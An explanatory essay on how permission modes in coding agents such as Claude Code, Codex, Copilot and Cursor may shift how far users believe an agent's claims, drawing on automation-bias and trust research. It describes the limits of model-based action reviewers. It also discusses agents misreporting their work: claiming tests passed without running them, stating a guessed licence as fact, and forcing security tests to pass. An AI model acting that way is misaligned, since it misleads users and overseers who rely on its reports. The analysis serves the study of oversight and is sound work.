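# How automation settings change what users expect of an assistant's honesty

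## Permission modes, agents' claims and what it means to expect honesty

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. The user describes a task, and the agent reads and edits files, runs commands and then writes an account of what it did. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, and GitHub Copilot in Microsoft's VS Code editor. Because agents can delete files or send data over a network, each of these products has a permission mode, a setting that determines which actions need approval and from whom. Under manual approval, the agent asks the user before it acts, while under auto-approve it acts without asking, though in some versions a second model checks the action first.

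These settings exist to limit damage and save time, but they may also affect how readily users believe an agent. A user who has stopped approving each of an agent's edits may, without noticing, have also stopped doubting its claims, including claims unrelated to the edits.

### One session, told twice

Suppose a developer maintains a program that sends invoices. She asks Claude Code to fix a rounding error in the discount calculation and also asks whether the licence of the program's PDF library allows the company to sell the program.

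In the first version, she is working under manual approval. The agent proposes a change to one file and stops, and she reads the changed lines and accepts them. It stops again before running the tests. Anthropic's documentation shows the prompt for this case. It has a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, a note that the command requires approval, and four options: yes, yes and don't ask again about that command, yes and switch to auto mode, or no. She picks the plain yes. A minute later the agent writes that it has corrected the rounding in the discount file, that the tests pass, that discounts are now correct in every currency, and that the library's licence allows commercial use.

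In the second version, the session runs in auto mode. She types the same request, the agent edits the same file and runs the same tests, and the same four statements appear on the screen, word for word. This time the session never pauses for her approval. Claude Code allows ordinary edits inside the project folder without review, and it sends the test command to a second model, the classifier, unless a rule she has saved already covers it.

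In the first version she decided whether to allow an edit and whether to allow a command, and in the second she made no decisions. She approved the command before there was any test result to look at. Neither decision concerned the licence. Even in Manual mode, Claude Code reads files in the working folder without asking, and it needs no permission to write a sentence in its reply. The agent could have opened the licence text or answered from what the model learned in training, and she would have seen the same prompts either way. She therefore has the same evidence about the licence in both versions, so if she believes the agent's sentence about it more readily in one of them, it is for some other reason.

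### What the modes let through

Current products handle permission in four basic ways, often combined within one mode: the agent asks each time, the user sets standing rules, a model reviews actions in the user's place, or nobody checks.

Modes that ask before every action are becoming rare. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a Manual mode that stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the company deprecated its "Ask Every Time" mode in May 2026, and a user who wants it back has to choose the Allowlist mode and leave the list empty. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommends Codex's "Ask for approval" mode for most tasks. Despite its name, this mode lets Codex edit files in the workspace and run routine local commands without asking. Codex does ask before using the internet or going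 outside the workspace. The invoice session could therefore run from start to finish in this mode without one question.

A standing rule approves a class of actions in advance. When a Claude Code user tells the program not to ask again about a shell command, the program normally saves a rule that applies to future sessions in the same repository, but an approval for file edits expires when the session ends. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, VS Code lets a user approve a command prefix, a website or a folder for one session or permanently.

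In automated review, a model takes over the user's job of approving an agent's actions. The motive was practical, as Anthropic explained in its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*: users can't start a long task and walk away if every file write and command needs a click. Products differ in which actions they send to the reviewer and what happens after a refusal. VS Code sends the user any call that the reviewing model does not approve. Claude Code normally returns the refusal to the agent, which looks for another approach, and resumes prompting the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. Codex sends the reviewer only those actions that would otherwise have paused for a person's approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

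Even the modes with no review interrupt a few actions. By default, for example, Claude Code still interrupts a command it recognises as deleting the user's home directory. Anthropic tells users to run its no-review mode only in containers and similar isolated environments.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot in VS Code | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the user | Manual | Ask for approval (mainly at the workspace boundary) | Manual permissions | Allowlist, with an empty list |
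| Standing rules | Allow rules; acceptEdits for file edits | Command-prefix rules | Saved approvals | Allowlist |
| A model reviews | Auto mode | Auto-review | Assisted permissions | Auto-review |
| No review | bypassPermissions | Full access | Allow all | Run Everything |
| Default or recommended mode, late 2026 | Auto mode | Ask for approval | Manual permissions | Auto-review |

The modes in the table differ in what the agent may do as well as in how often it prompts the user, so they don't form a simple scale from many prompts to few. Codex has two separate controls, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes as layers. The sandbox uses the operating system to limit what a command can reach, and the approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask. A user can combine a read-only sandbox with a policy of never asking, in which case the agent can't change anything even though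 it never prompts. Claude Code's dontAsk mode similarly refuses every call that would otherwise have produced a prompt. An experiment that counts prompts therefore measures something different from one that varies how much the agent may do.

Alexandra Michael and Franziska Roesner, computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reports that the products tended towards two extremes. Users either kept control but had to answer frequent prompts, or avoided the prompts by leaving decisions to a model whose workings they could barely see or adjust.

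### Four kinds of claim

Here, a claim is any statement by the agent that can be true or false. The message at the end of the invoice session contains four claims, which differ in what is needed to check them.

- **What the agent changed.** "I corrected the rounding in the discount file." A comparison of the files before and after settles it.
- **What the agent checked.** "The tests pass", taken as a report that it ran them and saw them pass. The record of commands and their output settles it.
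- **How the code or system behaves.** "Discounts now come out right in every currency." Someone has to run the program or reason through it. A passing test suite is partial evidence, good for the cases that somebody thought to write a test for.
- **Facts about the wider world.** "The licence allows commercial use." The user has to go to the licence text itself, for the version of the library the program actually uses.

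The agent's work report is its account of what it did, checked and achieved. The licence statement appears in the same message and tone but isn't part of that report.

A permission mode controls an agent's actions but doesn't verify any of the four kinds of claims. Manual approval comes closest with claims about changes, because the user has seen the edit. But she hasn't seen whether it works, and in auto mode she can see the same edit afterwards by comparing file versions. Approval doesn't help with claims about checks, because she gives it before the check runs. The approval prompt also includes the agent's own description of the command, which can be wrong. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises users to review the actual inputs to a tool and "not only the agent's explanation".

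Replacing the user with a reviewing model doesn't change this. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from its classifier's input so that the classifier will "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said", as John Hughes writes in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A reviewer designed this way can't catch a false statement about a licence. The Codex reviewer sees some of the agent's messages, but its task is to decide whether a particular action should run. Claude Code's default list of blocked actions is a partial exception. It includes deleting a test that guards security behaviour or forcing it to pass. This protects one source of evidence for a claim about checks, but the list doesn't mention rounding tests.

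In *Permissions and Safety*, Salesforce tells users of its agent that permission modes do not replace code review, since the agent can write code that compiles but contains logic errors. The same page labels the least restrictive mode "Bypass (trust all)", an unfortunate name for a setting that controls only actions. Researchers who design permission systems have also treated permissions as controls on actions. Of the 21 proposed systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, 15 had a stated security goal. Three were designed to prevent data leaks, and twelve to keep the agent's overall course of action under control. Michael and Roesner's classification has no category for false reports to the user.

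### Trust, reliance and verification

Trust, reliance and verification are different things, though people confuse them in everyday speech. Trust is an attitude. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), a much-used management paper by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor them. Reliance is behaviour. The developer relies on the licence claim when the company ships the product. Verification is checking a claim against something other than the agent's word, such as the file comparison, the test output or the licence.

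People often rely on an agent's claims without fully trusting them, or check them despite trusting the agent. A developer with a deadline may rely on a test report she half disbelieves, while another may trust the agent but still read every change because the team's rules require it. The choice of permission mode is therefore a poor measure of trust in what the agent says. Someone who turns off all checks inside a disposable container is relying on the container, and someone in auto mode is relying partly on the classifier. Anthropic advises using auto mode when the user trusts "the general direction" of a task, which requires less trust than believing every statement the agent makes at the end.

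### Accuracy and honesty

A claim is accurate if it is true. Whether it is honest depends on how it relates to the speaker's grounds for it, and a claim can be accurate but dishonest, or honest but inaccurate.

The test report can be wrong because of an honest mistake. Suppose the invoice repository holds two packages, and `npm test` at the top level runs the tests for only one of them. The agent runs the command, sees every test pass and says so, but a discount test fails in the other package. The user now believes something false about her program because the agent overlooked a detail of the configuration, though it reported what it saw. Anthropic uses the same term for a similar error in actions, such as when an agent confuses a shared resource with one set aside for testing and does more damage than it expected.

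Suppose the agent never opened the licence file but stated as fact that the library allows commercial use, because many similar libraries have permissive licences. Even if the claim is true, the agent presented a guess as a finding. The same guess would have been honest if the agent had written that the licence probably allows commercial use but that it had not read the text. Unsupported claims like this are hard to catch because a capable model guesses well. A user who spot-checks its answers will mostly find them correct and learn little about how the agent arrived at them.

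An agent can also make unsupported claims about its own work. It overclaims when it reports work or results that its records contradict or do not support, such as saying that tests passed when its log contains no test run.

A user can decide whether to check an agent's claim without settling the contested question of whether a language model can lie, in the sense of intending to deceive. What matters to her is expected honesty, which is how likely she thinks it is that the agent has grounds for what it asserts and discloses what it did not do. It isn't always clear what counts as grounds. A model's memory of a popular library's licence, for example, is a weak ground, because licences can change between versions and the agent cannot show where the memory came from.

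Mayer, Davis and Schoorman also identified three qualities that make someone seem trustworthy. Ability is competence in some domain. Benevolence is good will towards the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles which that person finds acceptable. The scheme was meant for people in organisations and fits software less well, especially for benevolence, where a user may be judging the company behind the product. Still, it distinguishes the two examples well. The incomplete test run damages the developer's trust in the agent's ability, because she learns that it can misread a test configuration. The licence guess was right, but it damages her trust in the agent's integrity once she discovers that the agent never opened the file. Neither has to affect her view of its benevolence, which would suffer if she concluded that the agent, or its maker, preferred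 a pleasing answer to a useful one.

She often cannot tell from the message alone whether a failure is one of competence or honesty. The agent could write "The tests pass" after running half the tests or none, and she would have to check the log to find out which. The difference affects how far she should trust it on the licence. In the 1995 account, ability belongs to a domain, so a long run of clean edits is little reason to think that the agent reads licences well. Integrity is less tied to a domain. If the agent has shown that it reports only what it has checked in the code, a user has some reason to expect the same care elsewhere. A permission mode by itself is not evidence of the agent's ability or its integrity.

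## How a permission setting could change belief in a claim

If a user checks fewer of an agent's claims after switching from manual approval to auto-approve, she may have come to believe the agent more, or checking may now take more effort than it is worth.

### When a check is worth making

A user verifies a claim when p × L is greater than c, where p is her estimate of the chance that the claim is false, L is what she loses if she relies on a false claim, and c is the burden of checking it.

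The agent has told the developer with the invoice program that discounts now come out right in every currency. If that is false, she will lose 60 minutes finding the bad invoices and sending new ones. She thinks one such claim in ten is false, so she would lose 6 minutes on average by relying on it unchecked. Trying a few currencies by hand takes only 5 minutes, so she checks.

If p falls to 6%, the expected loss drops to 3.6 minutes and she stops checking. She also stops if p stays at 10% but c rises to 8 minutes. This could easily happen in auto mode, because she hasn't followed the edits and has to work out what to test before she can test it. Her behaviour looks the same in both cases, but only the fall in p can reflect a change in how honest she expects the agent to be, so a fall in checking doesn't prove that her expectation changed. Even a lower p could mean that she thinks the agent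 is more skilful but no more honest.

The loss can change too. If she is working on a disposable copy of the code, she might lose 40 minutes to a false claim instead of 60. The expected loss is then 4 minutes, and again she has no reason to check.

There is good evidence that people respond to effort and stakes in this way. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), 731 participants across five studies looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers when the maze was hard, because following the explanation then took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations made no difference when the maze was easy. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow or a correct answer paid more. These studies manipulated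 c and L but did not examine trust, so they can't show how p changes.

The simple rule assumes that a check always finds the error and that fixing it is free. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, drop both assumptions in a mathematical model of a worker who can hand a task to an AI and choose how hard to check the result. Put in the letters used here, checking pays in their model when

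p × d × (r × S − w) > c

where d is the chance that the check detects an error, S is the difference to the worker between success and failure, r is the chance that she succeeds when she redoes the task, and w is the cost of redoing it. The part in brackets is L after allowing for the work of repair. Suppose that L is still 60 minutes on this reckoning, but the developer's quick test would catch only 60% of currency errors. Her expected gain from checking is 10% × 0.6 × 60, or 3.6 minutes, exactly as if p had fallen to 6%.

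Huang and colleagues also prove that a very small difference in how well a rational worker detects errors can be enough to move her from delegating with checks to delegating without any. Their model produces this jump without any bias or mistaken belief, so a user could suddenly check far less after a change of mode without having changed their opinion of the agent.

### Claims that nobody checks

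Less checking can, however, change p later. Suppose an agent makes 100 claims and 10 are false. A user who checks half of them at random finds about 5 false ones. If she checks only a tenth, she finds about 1. The agent seems to have improved, but she found fewer false claims only because she checked fewer. About one in ten of the claims she checked was false both times. With only ten checks, she also has about a one-in-three chance of finding no false claims.

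A careful user would estimate p by dividing the errors she found by the checks she made. A user who remembers only the errors, and counts every unchecked claim as true, badly underestimates p. After checking half the claims, she puts p at 5%, so the expected loss is 3 minutes and a 5-minute check seems wasteful. After checking a tenth, she puts it at 1%. Each time she checks less, her estimate falls, which seems to justify checking even less. A setting that at first only made checking more laborious could therefore raise the honesty she expects, even though the agent has not improved.

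Whether this happens depends on what people assume about the claims they don't check. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates users who can do a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. Users who verify an answer learn how good it was, while those who accept it unchecked get a weaker signal that is biased in the answer's favour. When seeing peers accept answers unchecked makes users more inclined to do the same, an index of reliance on bad answers rises from about 0.30 to 0.51. But the model assumes the favourable bias, so the simulation can't show whether real users are this optimistic.

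*Constructivist Coding* (2007) reports that people who learned from selective feedback reconstructed their experience from general knowledge of the task, filling in the outcomes they never saw with the ones they had expected. A user who did the same with an agent would count an unchecked claim as true because she had thought it probably was, and her estimate of how often the agent's claims are false would drift down. Selective feedback did not make the participants' decisions worse, however, so this kind of distorted memory need not lead to bad choices.

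Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with a language model in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. In their third experiment, some of the 420 students discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. In the fifth, both versions argued against a correct answer that the student felt sure of. Among students who never learned the correct answers, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 48%, and the one that had always been right persuaded 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

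In an earlier experiment in the series, also without feedback, users' reliance on the assistant started high and stayed level over the conversations. This doesn't fit the idea that p drifts steadily down as claims go unchecked. It suggests that users may readily believe an agent from the beginning, and that a setting that reduces checking mostly keeps them from seeing evidence that would have made them doubt it.

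### Routes to higher belief

Other explanations have belief rising for reasons that don't depend on how many claims the user checks.

After seeing edit after edit go through without harm, she may conclude that the agent is dependable and so trust what it writes about licences too. Edward Thorndike described this general habit in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). Army officers had rated their men separately on qualities such as intelligence, physique and character, but the ratings agreed too closely, as though one overall impression had influenced them all.

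Jones and colleagues found something similar among the students who did learn the correct answers after each conversation. An assistant that had been right four times persuaded 67% of them to accept a wrong answer on the fifth question, compared with 21% for an assistant that had been wrong four times. A good record therefore made a later false claim much more persuasive. But the record and the false claim both involved answers to the same sort of question. Believing an assistant's claim about a licence because its edits were harmless is a longer step, and experiments on system-wide trust, in which people treat a system's separate functions as one, test it more directly.

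One difficulty with this route is that clean edits accumulate under manual approval too. The mode matters only if users give the agent more credit when they haven't approved each step. Research on supervisors suggests that they might. In *To Build Trust, Cut Down on Surveillance*, Pfeffer argues that monitoring makes employers trust their employees less, citing a classic study by the social psychologist Lloyd Strickland. Supervisors in that study who had watched one worker more closely than another trusted the closely watched worker less, although both had done equally well. A supervisor who watches can't tell how much of the good work is due to the watching. A developer who approves every edit is in the same position, whereas in auto mode she has only the agent to credit.

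A user may also think better of the agent to justify her choice to delegate. Leon Festinger's *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957) holds that people find it uncomfortable when their beliefs clash with what they have done, and often adjust the beliefs. Someone who has just let an agent run unsupervised therefore has a motive to decide that it is reliable. The bias may even begin before the choice. In *When deciding creates overconfidence*, Boyle, Russo and Kim (2024) found that entrepreneurs weighing a series of facts about an option distorted the information while they were still deciding whether to accept it, which left them overconfident. Neither work is about believing a machine's statements. If the mechanism does affect such beliefs, it should do so in people who picked the mode themselves, and not in a developer whose employer picked it for her.

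Many users never pick a mode, and they may read the default as the maker's recommendation. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, reported four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. They concluded that people stay with a default partly because the choice of default can reveal what the policymaker thinks. A later replication with 602 Americans, *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, reproduced three of the four experiments. When people were enrolled by default, participants inferred that the policymakers would enrol themselves and thought others should too.

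A developer who finds Claude Code already in auto mode could similarly infer that Anthropic thinks the agent can be left alone. The replication also found that people saw a default of not enrolling as closer to having no default than a default of enrolling was. If permission modes work the same way, users will infer more from a default that lets the agent act than from one that makes it ask for permission.

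This inference is still about actions. A company that recommends auto-approve is recommending that users let the agent edit files, and the user extends this to its statements about licences. People also keep defaults for reasons that involve no inference. *Default pull* lists inattention, reluctance to give up what one already has, and the effort of switching. A user who has never noticed the setting can't have concluded anything from it.

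### Why belief might stay the same

The opposing view is that deciding whether to let an agent act is separate from deciding whether to believe it. A user making the first decision considers what damage the agent could do and whether she could undo it. If the agent works in a container and she can restore the repository in a minute, she can let it edit all day even if she thinks its reports are careless.

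Developers do talk about autonomy in terms of containment. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents what would make them grant more autonomy. In 59% of the 175 answers coded, developers wanted agents that were bounded, observable or reversible. One wanted it to be difficult for an agent "to create a large, silent failure". Limits on access and a way to undo mistakes have nothing to do with honesty, though observability has a little to do with it, since Wu and colleagues counted candid communication as part of it. Reliability was the most common request, at 66%, so for many developers the willingness to delegate depends on more than containment.

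A freer setting could even lead to more checking of results. Answering thirty approval prompts at ten seconds each takes five minutes, which is as long as the developer needs to test the discounts. If she no longer answers the prompts, she can spend that time checking the finished work.

The survey gives this idea mixed support. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the others to say that they often approved some type of action without a close look (61% and 67%). Evidently, people can review an agent's code carefully without closely checking each action it takes. But Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who granted more autonomy compensated by reviewing actions more closely or using more safeguards, and in many comparisons these developers reviewed actions less closely. The survey did not test whether they checked the agent's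 work reports more.

Another objection is that checking may not express distrust. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them students and frequent chatbot users, and found no relation between how far they trusted a chatbot's answers and whether they double-checked before acting on them (r = .01). One wrote that they usually trusted the answers but "always check the response". Pyae compares this to proofreading, which people do routinely whatever they think of the writer. The checking rule hardly applies to someone with such a habit, and their p could fall a long way before their behaviour changed.

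Pyae's respondents who liked to approve a chatbot's actions in advance trusted its answers slightly more than the others did, if anything (r = .19, though a second test that used only rank order found no reliable link). This doesn't fit well with the idea that manual approval is a sign of doubt. But the survey measured trust and checking with one question each and relied on self-reports, and its margin of error leaves room for a weak link between the two. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites other research in which trust did predict reliance, including the acceptance of wrong answers. Both findings could be right, because people who habitually check claims don't check all of them, and trust may affect what they do with the rest.

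Seeing less of the agent's work need not affect trust either. In *Trust, but verify?*, Goeschl and Jarke had 152 people play a game in which one player decides whether to trust another. Some players saw automatically whether their partner was trustworthy, while others could find out only by choosing to monitor them. The second group trusted no less than the first. Switching to auto-approve is similar, because the developer can still inspect each step but has to choose to look. This is weak evidence, though, because the players were dealing with other people rather than a coding agent.

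Manual approval may even make users believe a claim more. Pfeffer describes an effect he and the psychologist Robert Cialdini called "faith in supervision", in which people tend to rate work done under a supervisor's control above identical work done with less guidance. This is compatible with Strickland's study, which concerned opinions of the worker rather than the work. A developer who approved every edit might therefore think less of the agent but have more faith in this report, because she had a hand in what it describes.

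### Predictions for the four kinds of claim

The most useful difference between these accounts is in which claims a change of mode should affect. The table shows what each account predicts when a user switches from manual approval to auto-approve while the agent's claims stay the same.

| Account | What the agent changed | What the agent checked | How the code or system behaves | Facts about the wider world |
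|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalising from successful actions | Belief rises most | Belief rises | Belief rises | Belief rises only if trust is system-wide |
| Justifying the choice to delegate | Belief rises | Belief rises | Belief rises | Belief rises only if the user needs to think well of the whole agent |
| Reading the default as a recommendation | Belief rises | Belief rises | Belief rises | Belief rises only if the user takes it as a general endorsement |
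| Missing feedback from unchecked claims | Little change if the user still reads the edits | Belief rises | Belief rises until failures show up | Belief rises most |
| Checking becomes more laborious | Same belief, less checking | Same belief, less checking | Same belief, less checking | No change |
| Actions are reversible or sandboxed | Same belief, less checking | Same belief, less checking | Same belief, less checking before release | No change |
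| Checking results in place of steps | Same belief, more checking | Same belief, more checking | Same belief, more checking | Little change |
| Checking as a habit | No change | No change | No change | No change |

The two explanations, generalising from actions and missing feedback, predict nearly opposite patterns. A user who generalises from actions would first trust claims that resemble the successful edits, and would trust claims about the licence last. Missing feedback does the most harm where errors stay hidden longest. If discounts are wrong in one currency, a customer will probably complain, but a mistaken statement about a licence can go unnoticed for years.

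Justification and defaults predict the same pattern of claims, but in different people. Justification should raise belief among people who turned on auto-approve themselves, soon after they did so. The default should affect people who left the setting unchanged and know that the maker chose it. If an experimenter assigns the mode at random and tells participants so, neither should have much effect.

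If users check claims out of habit, the kind of claim would matter more than the permission setting. When asked which outputs they always verify, 68% of Pyae's respondents named factual content, 52% numbers and 48% work-related output. Based on those figures, users might check the claim about the licence more often than the one about rounding, under either setting.

The licence claim is the best test of whether a permission setting changes how honest users expect the agent to be. The licence text takes as long to read in auto mode as under manual approval, and shipping the program under the wrong licence costs the company just as much. Being able to undo an edit reduces neither the reading time nor that cost. If users in auto mode still think the agent's statement about the licence is more likely to be true, the effort of checking and the safety of the sandbox can't explain it. An experimenter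 would have to ask them how likely they think it is, because counting their checks wouldn't show this.

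## Automation experiments: what happens to checking when a system does more

Psychologists studied how automation affects checking long before coding agents existed, mostly using flight simulators, where an experimenter can plant a fault and record whether the person at the controls notices it. This gives firmer evidence than asking people how careful they are. But a missed fault shows only that someone didn't check, and people can stop checking without forming a higher opinion of the machine.

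### Missed faults in the cockpit

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple desktop flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand. An automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and participants had to catch any it missed. For some of them, the routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed either high or low throughout. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

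After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at catching its misses than people whose automation varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. Some of the constant automation was poor, so the complacency can't simply have been a response to a good aid.

The effect also depended on whether people had other tasks. When monitoring was their only task, they caught what the automation missed very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. A developer who switches to auto-approve and watches the agent work is in much the same position, but one who switches so that she can answer her email is closer to the people who were also steering and managing fuel.

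*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. In the experiment, 80 students each made eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't.

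Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Missing an event because the aid is silent is an error of omission, and following a wrong instruction is an error of commission. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of them. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although their instruments contradicted it.

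Professional pilots made the same kind of error in a simulated flight. The researchers had reminded them that the cockpit had five other indicators of an engine fire. When a false fire warning appeared, nearly all of them shut the engine down, yet in a questionnaire afterwards they said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Developers' survey answers about how carefully they check an agent's reports could easily differ from what they do in the same way.

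### Were the students wrong to rely on the aid?

Complacency means monitoring a system less closely than its error rate warrants, so a drop in monitoring alone doesn't establish it. Someone who checks a reliable machine less often may be using her time well. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller figures for what is evidently the same experiment, and they make the aid look better.

| Events | Average handled with the aid | Average handled without it |
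|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid caught about eleven more of the events it announced and about six fewer of the events it didn't. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the students without an aid did better, but that is true only of the twelve events on which the aid failed, not of the total. If all events matter equally, the students were better off with the aid, but probably not if one of the events it failed to announce is an engine fire.

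The students with the aid could also have kept watching the gauges, which they knew to be infallible and could read at a glance. The unaided group read the gauges successfully, which suggests that this was feasible. The students with the aid didn't use their spare attention to steer better, and they found the session just as difficult as the others did, so they seem to have given up useful checks and got nothing measurable in return. This makes the experiment unusually good evidence of bias. The 1993 experiment is less decisive, because a count of missed malfunctions doesn't show how often it was worth looking.

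For a coding agent, the closest equivalent to Skitka's gauges is the log of commands and their output. A developer who believes the agent when it reports that "the tests pass", even though the log on her screen shows a failure, is making the same mistake as the students. It is harder to call her biased if she accepts the agent's claim that discounts are right in every currency, because the log doesn't show whether that is true and she would have to design a test to find out.

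### Attention rather than belief

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Researchers had mostly studied complacency in people monitoring a system and automation bias in people taking advice from one. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that both depend heavily on how people distribute their attention. Someone with several tasks pays less attention to the automated one and more to the ones she must do herself. If nothing visibly goes wrong, she has no reason to check the automated task more, and she may check it even less over time. They found these effects in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that instructions do not prevent automation bias.

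A person may follow a machine's wrong instruction because she never looks at the instruments, because she looks but doesn't take in the contradictory reading, or because she notices the conflict and sides with the machine. The first two are failures of attention, while the third is a matter of belief. A developer can accept an agent's false test report in the same three ways. She might not open the log, she might scroll past the failure, or she might see it and assume that the agent had a good reason to ignore it. She clearly puts the agent's word above the evidence only in the last case.

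Skitka also asked the students how reliable they thought the aid was. On average, they estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They relied on it too much even though they underestimated it. Measuring only their opinion of the aid would have suggested that they were, if anything, too sceptical. This is strong evidence that people can check a machine less without expecting more of it.

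Students made more errors of both kinds if they thought that the aid helped them respond accurately or let them hand over responsibility for the gauges. Aviation Today describes one possible explanation, social loafing, in which people try less hard when they share a task with others, and perhaps also when they share it with a computer. If so, automated review might also lead users to check less, because they could feel that the reviewing model has taken over their share of the checking, including checks that it doesn't make.

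In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify or giving them a partner. Explaining automation bias to them beforehand did reduce commission errors, with students obeying an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. However, they missed just as many unannounced events.

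### Levels of automation

Skitka's students either had an aid or didn't, but a user who picks a permission mode chooses how much an agent does. Researchers call these degrees levels of automation, and Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-step scale for them in 1978. In the scale's usual form, a computer on the fifth step carries out its suggestion if the human approves. On the seventh it acts and then always informs the human, and on the tenth it acts and ignores the human. Manual approval corresponds roughly to the fifth step and auto-approve followed by a work report to the seventh, but no step covers a computer that gives the human wrong information.

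In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added a second dimension, the stage of the work that the machine does. The machine can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry it out, and designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted both a higher level and a later stage as more automation. For each outcome, they calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and measures how consistently the outcome rises or falls as automation increases, but not by how much. Routine performance improved with more automation (+0.51, from 16 experiments). When the automation broke down and people had to take over, they performed worse if more had been automated (−0.34, from nine). Onnasch and colleagues compare this pattern to a lumberjack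 felling trees, where taller trees have farther to fall. Situation awareness, or knowing what state the system is in and where it is heading, also declined with more automation (−0.29, from eleven).

The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments that compared automation that helps people analyse a situation with automation that helps them choose or carry out an action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, though the second figure is less reliable because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. A coding agent already chooses the action under manual approval. The agent chose the edit to the discount file, and the developer only accepted it. The finding therefore applies better to a developer who moves from a chatbot that explains the rounding error to an agent that proposes a fix than to one who turns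 on auto-approve.

The weaker pattern across all the experiments is the one that applies to a move from manual approval to auto-approve. People who hand over more of the work tend to know less about what is going on and to cope worse when they have to take over. If the agent gets stuck halfway through the discount change in auto mode, the developer will probably find it harder to finish the job herself. Checking a finished change will also take more work, so she may check less, whatever she believes about the agent. But neither situation awareness nor performance after a breakdown measures whether people believe what a machine tells them.

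Of the eleven experiments on situation awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no difference and two found that it rose. Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection of studies reasonable, but they doubt that results like these can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system. They argue that such systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from experiments. A company's invoicing software, with years of accumulated code and several outside services, may well be complex enough for their objection to apply.

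### What the name of a setting suggests

Users also learn something from a mode's name, such as "Auto mode", "Full access" or Salesforce's "Bypass (trust all)". The best evidence that such names matter comes from cars. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, surveyed 2,005 American drivers about systems that steer and control speed but need constant supervision. Interviewers gave each driver two of five system names, chosen at random, and asked whether various activities would be safe while each system was on. Drivers were most likely to call each activity safe when the system was named "Autopilot".

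The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which conducted the survey, published some of the results in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33% thought so for any of the other names, which included "Super Cruise" and "ProPilot Assist". Six per cent thought that a nap would be safe with "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the others. The interviewers gave no brands or descriptions, so the answers could depend only on the name and whatever people had already heard about it. Tesla's Autopilot had been in the news a great deal, so some drivers may have been thinking of the product itself.

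Jeremiah Singer and James Jenness tested 90 drivers on the road for the AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020). They trained all the drivers to use the same system in the same model of car. Half the drivers received training that called the system "AutonoDrive" and emphasized its abilities and convenience, while the other half received training that called it "DriveAssist" and emphasized its limits and the driver's responsibility. Neither version contained anything false or left out important safety information.

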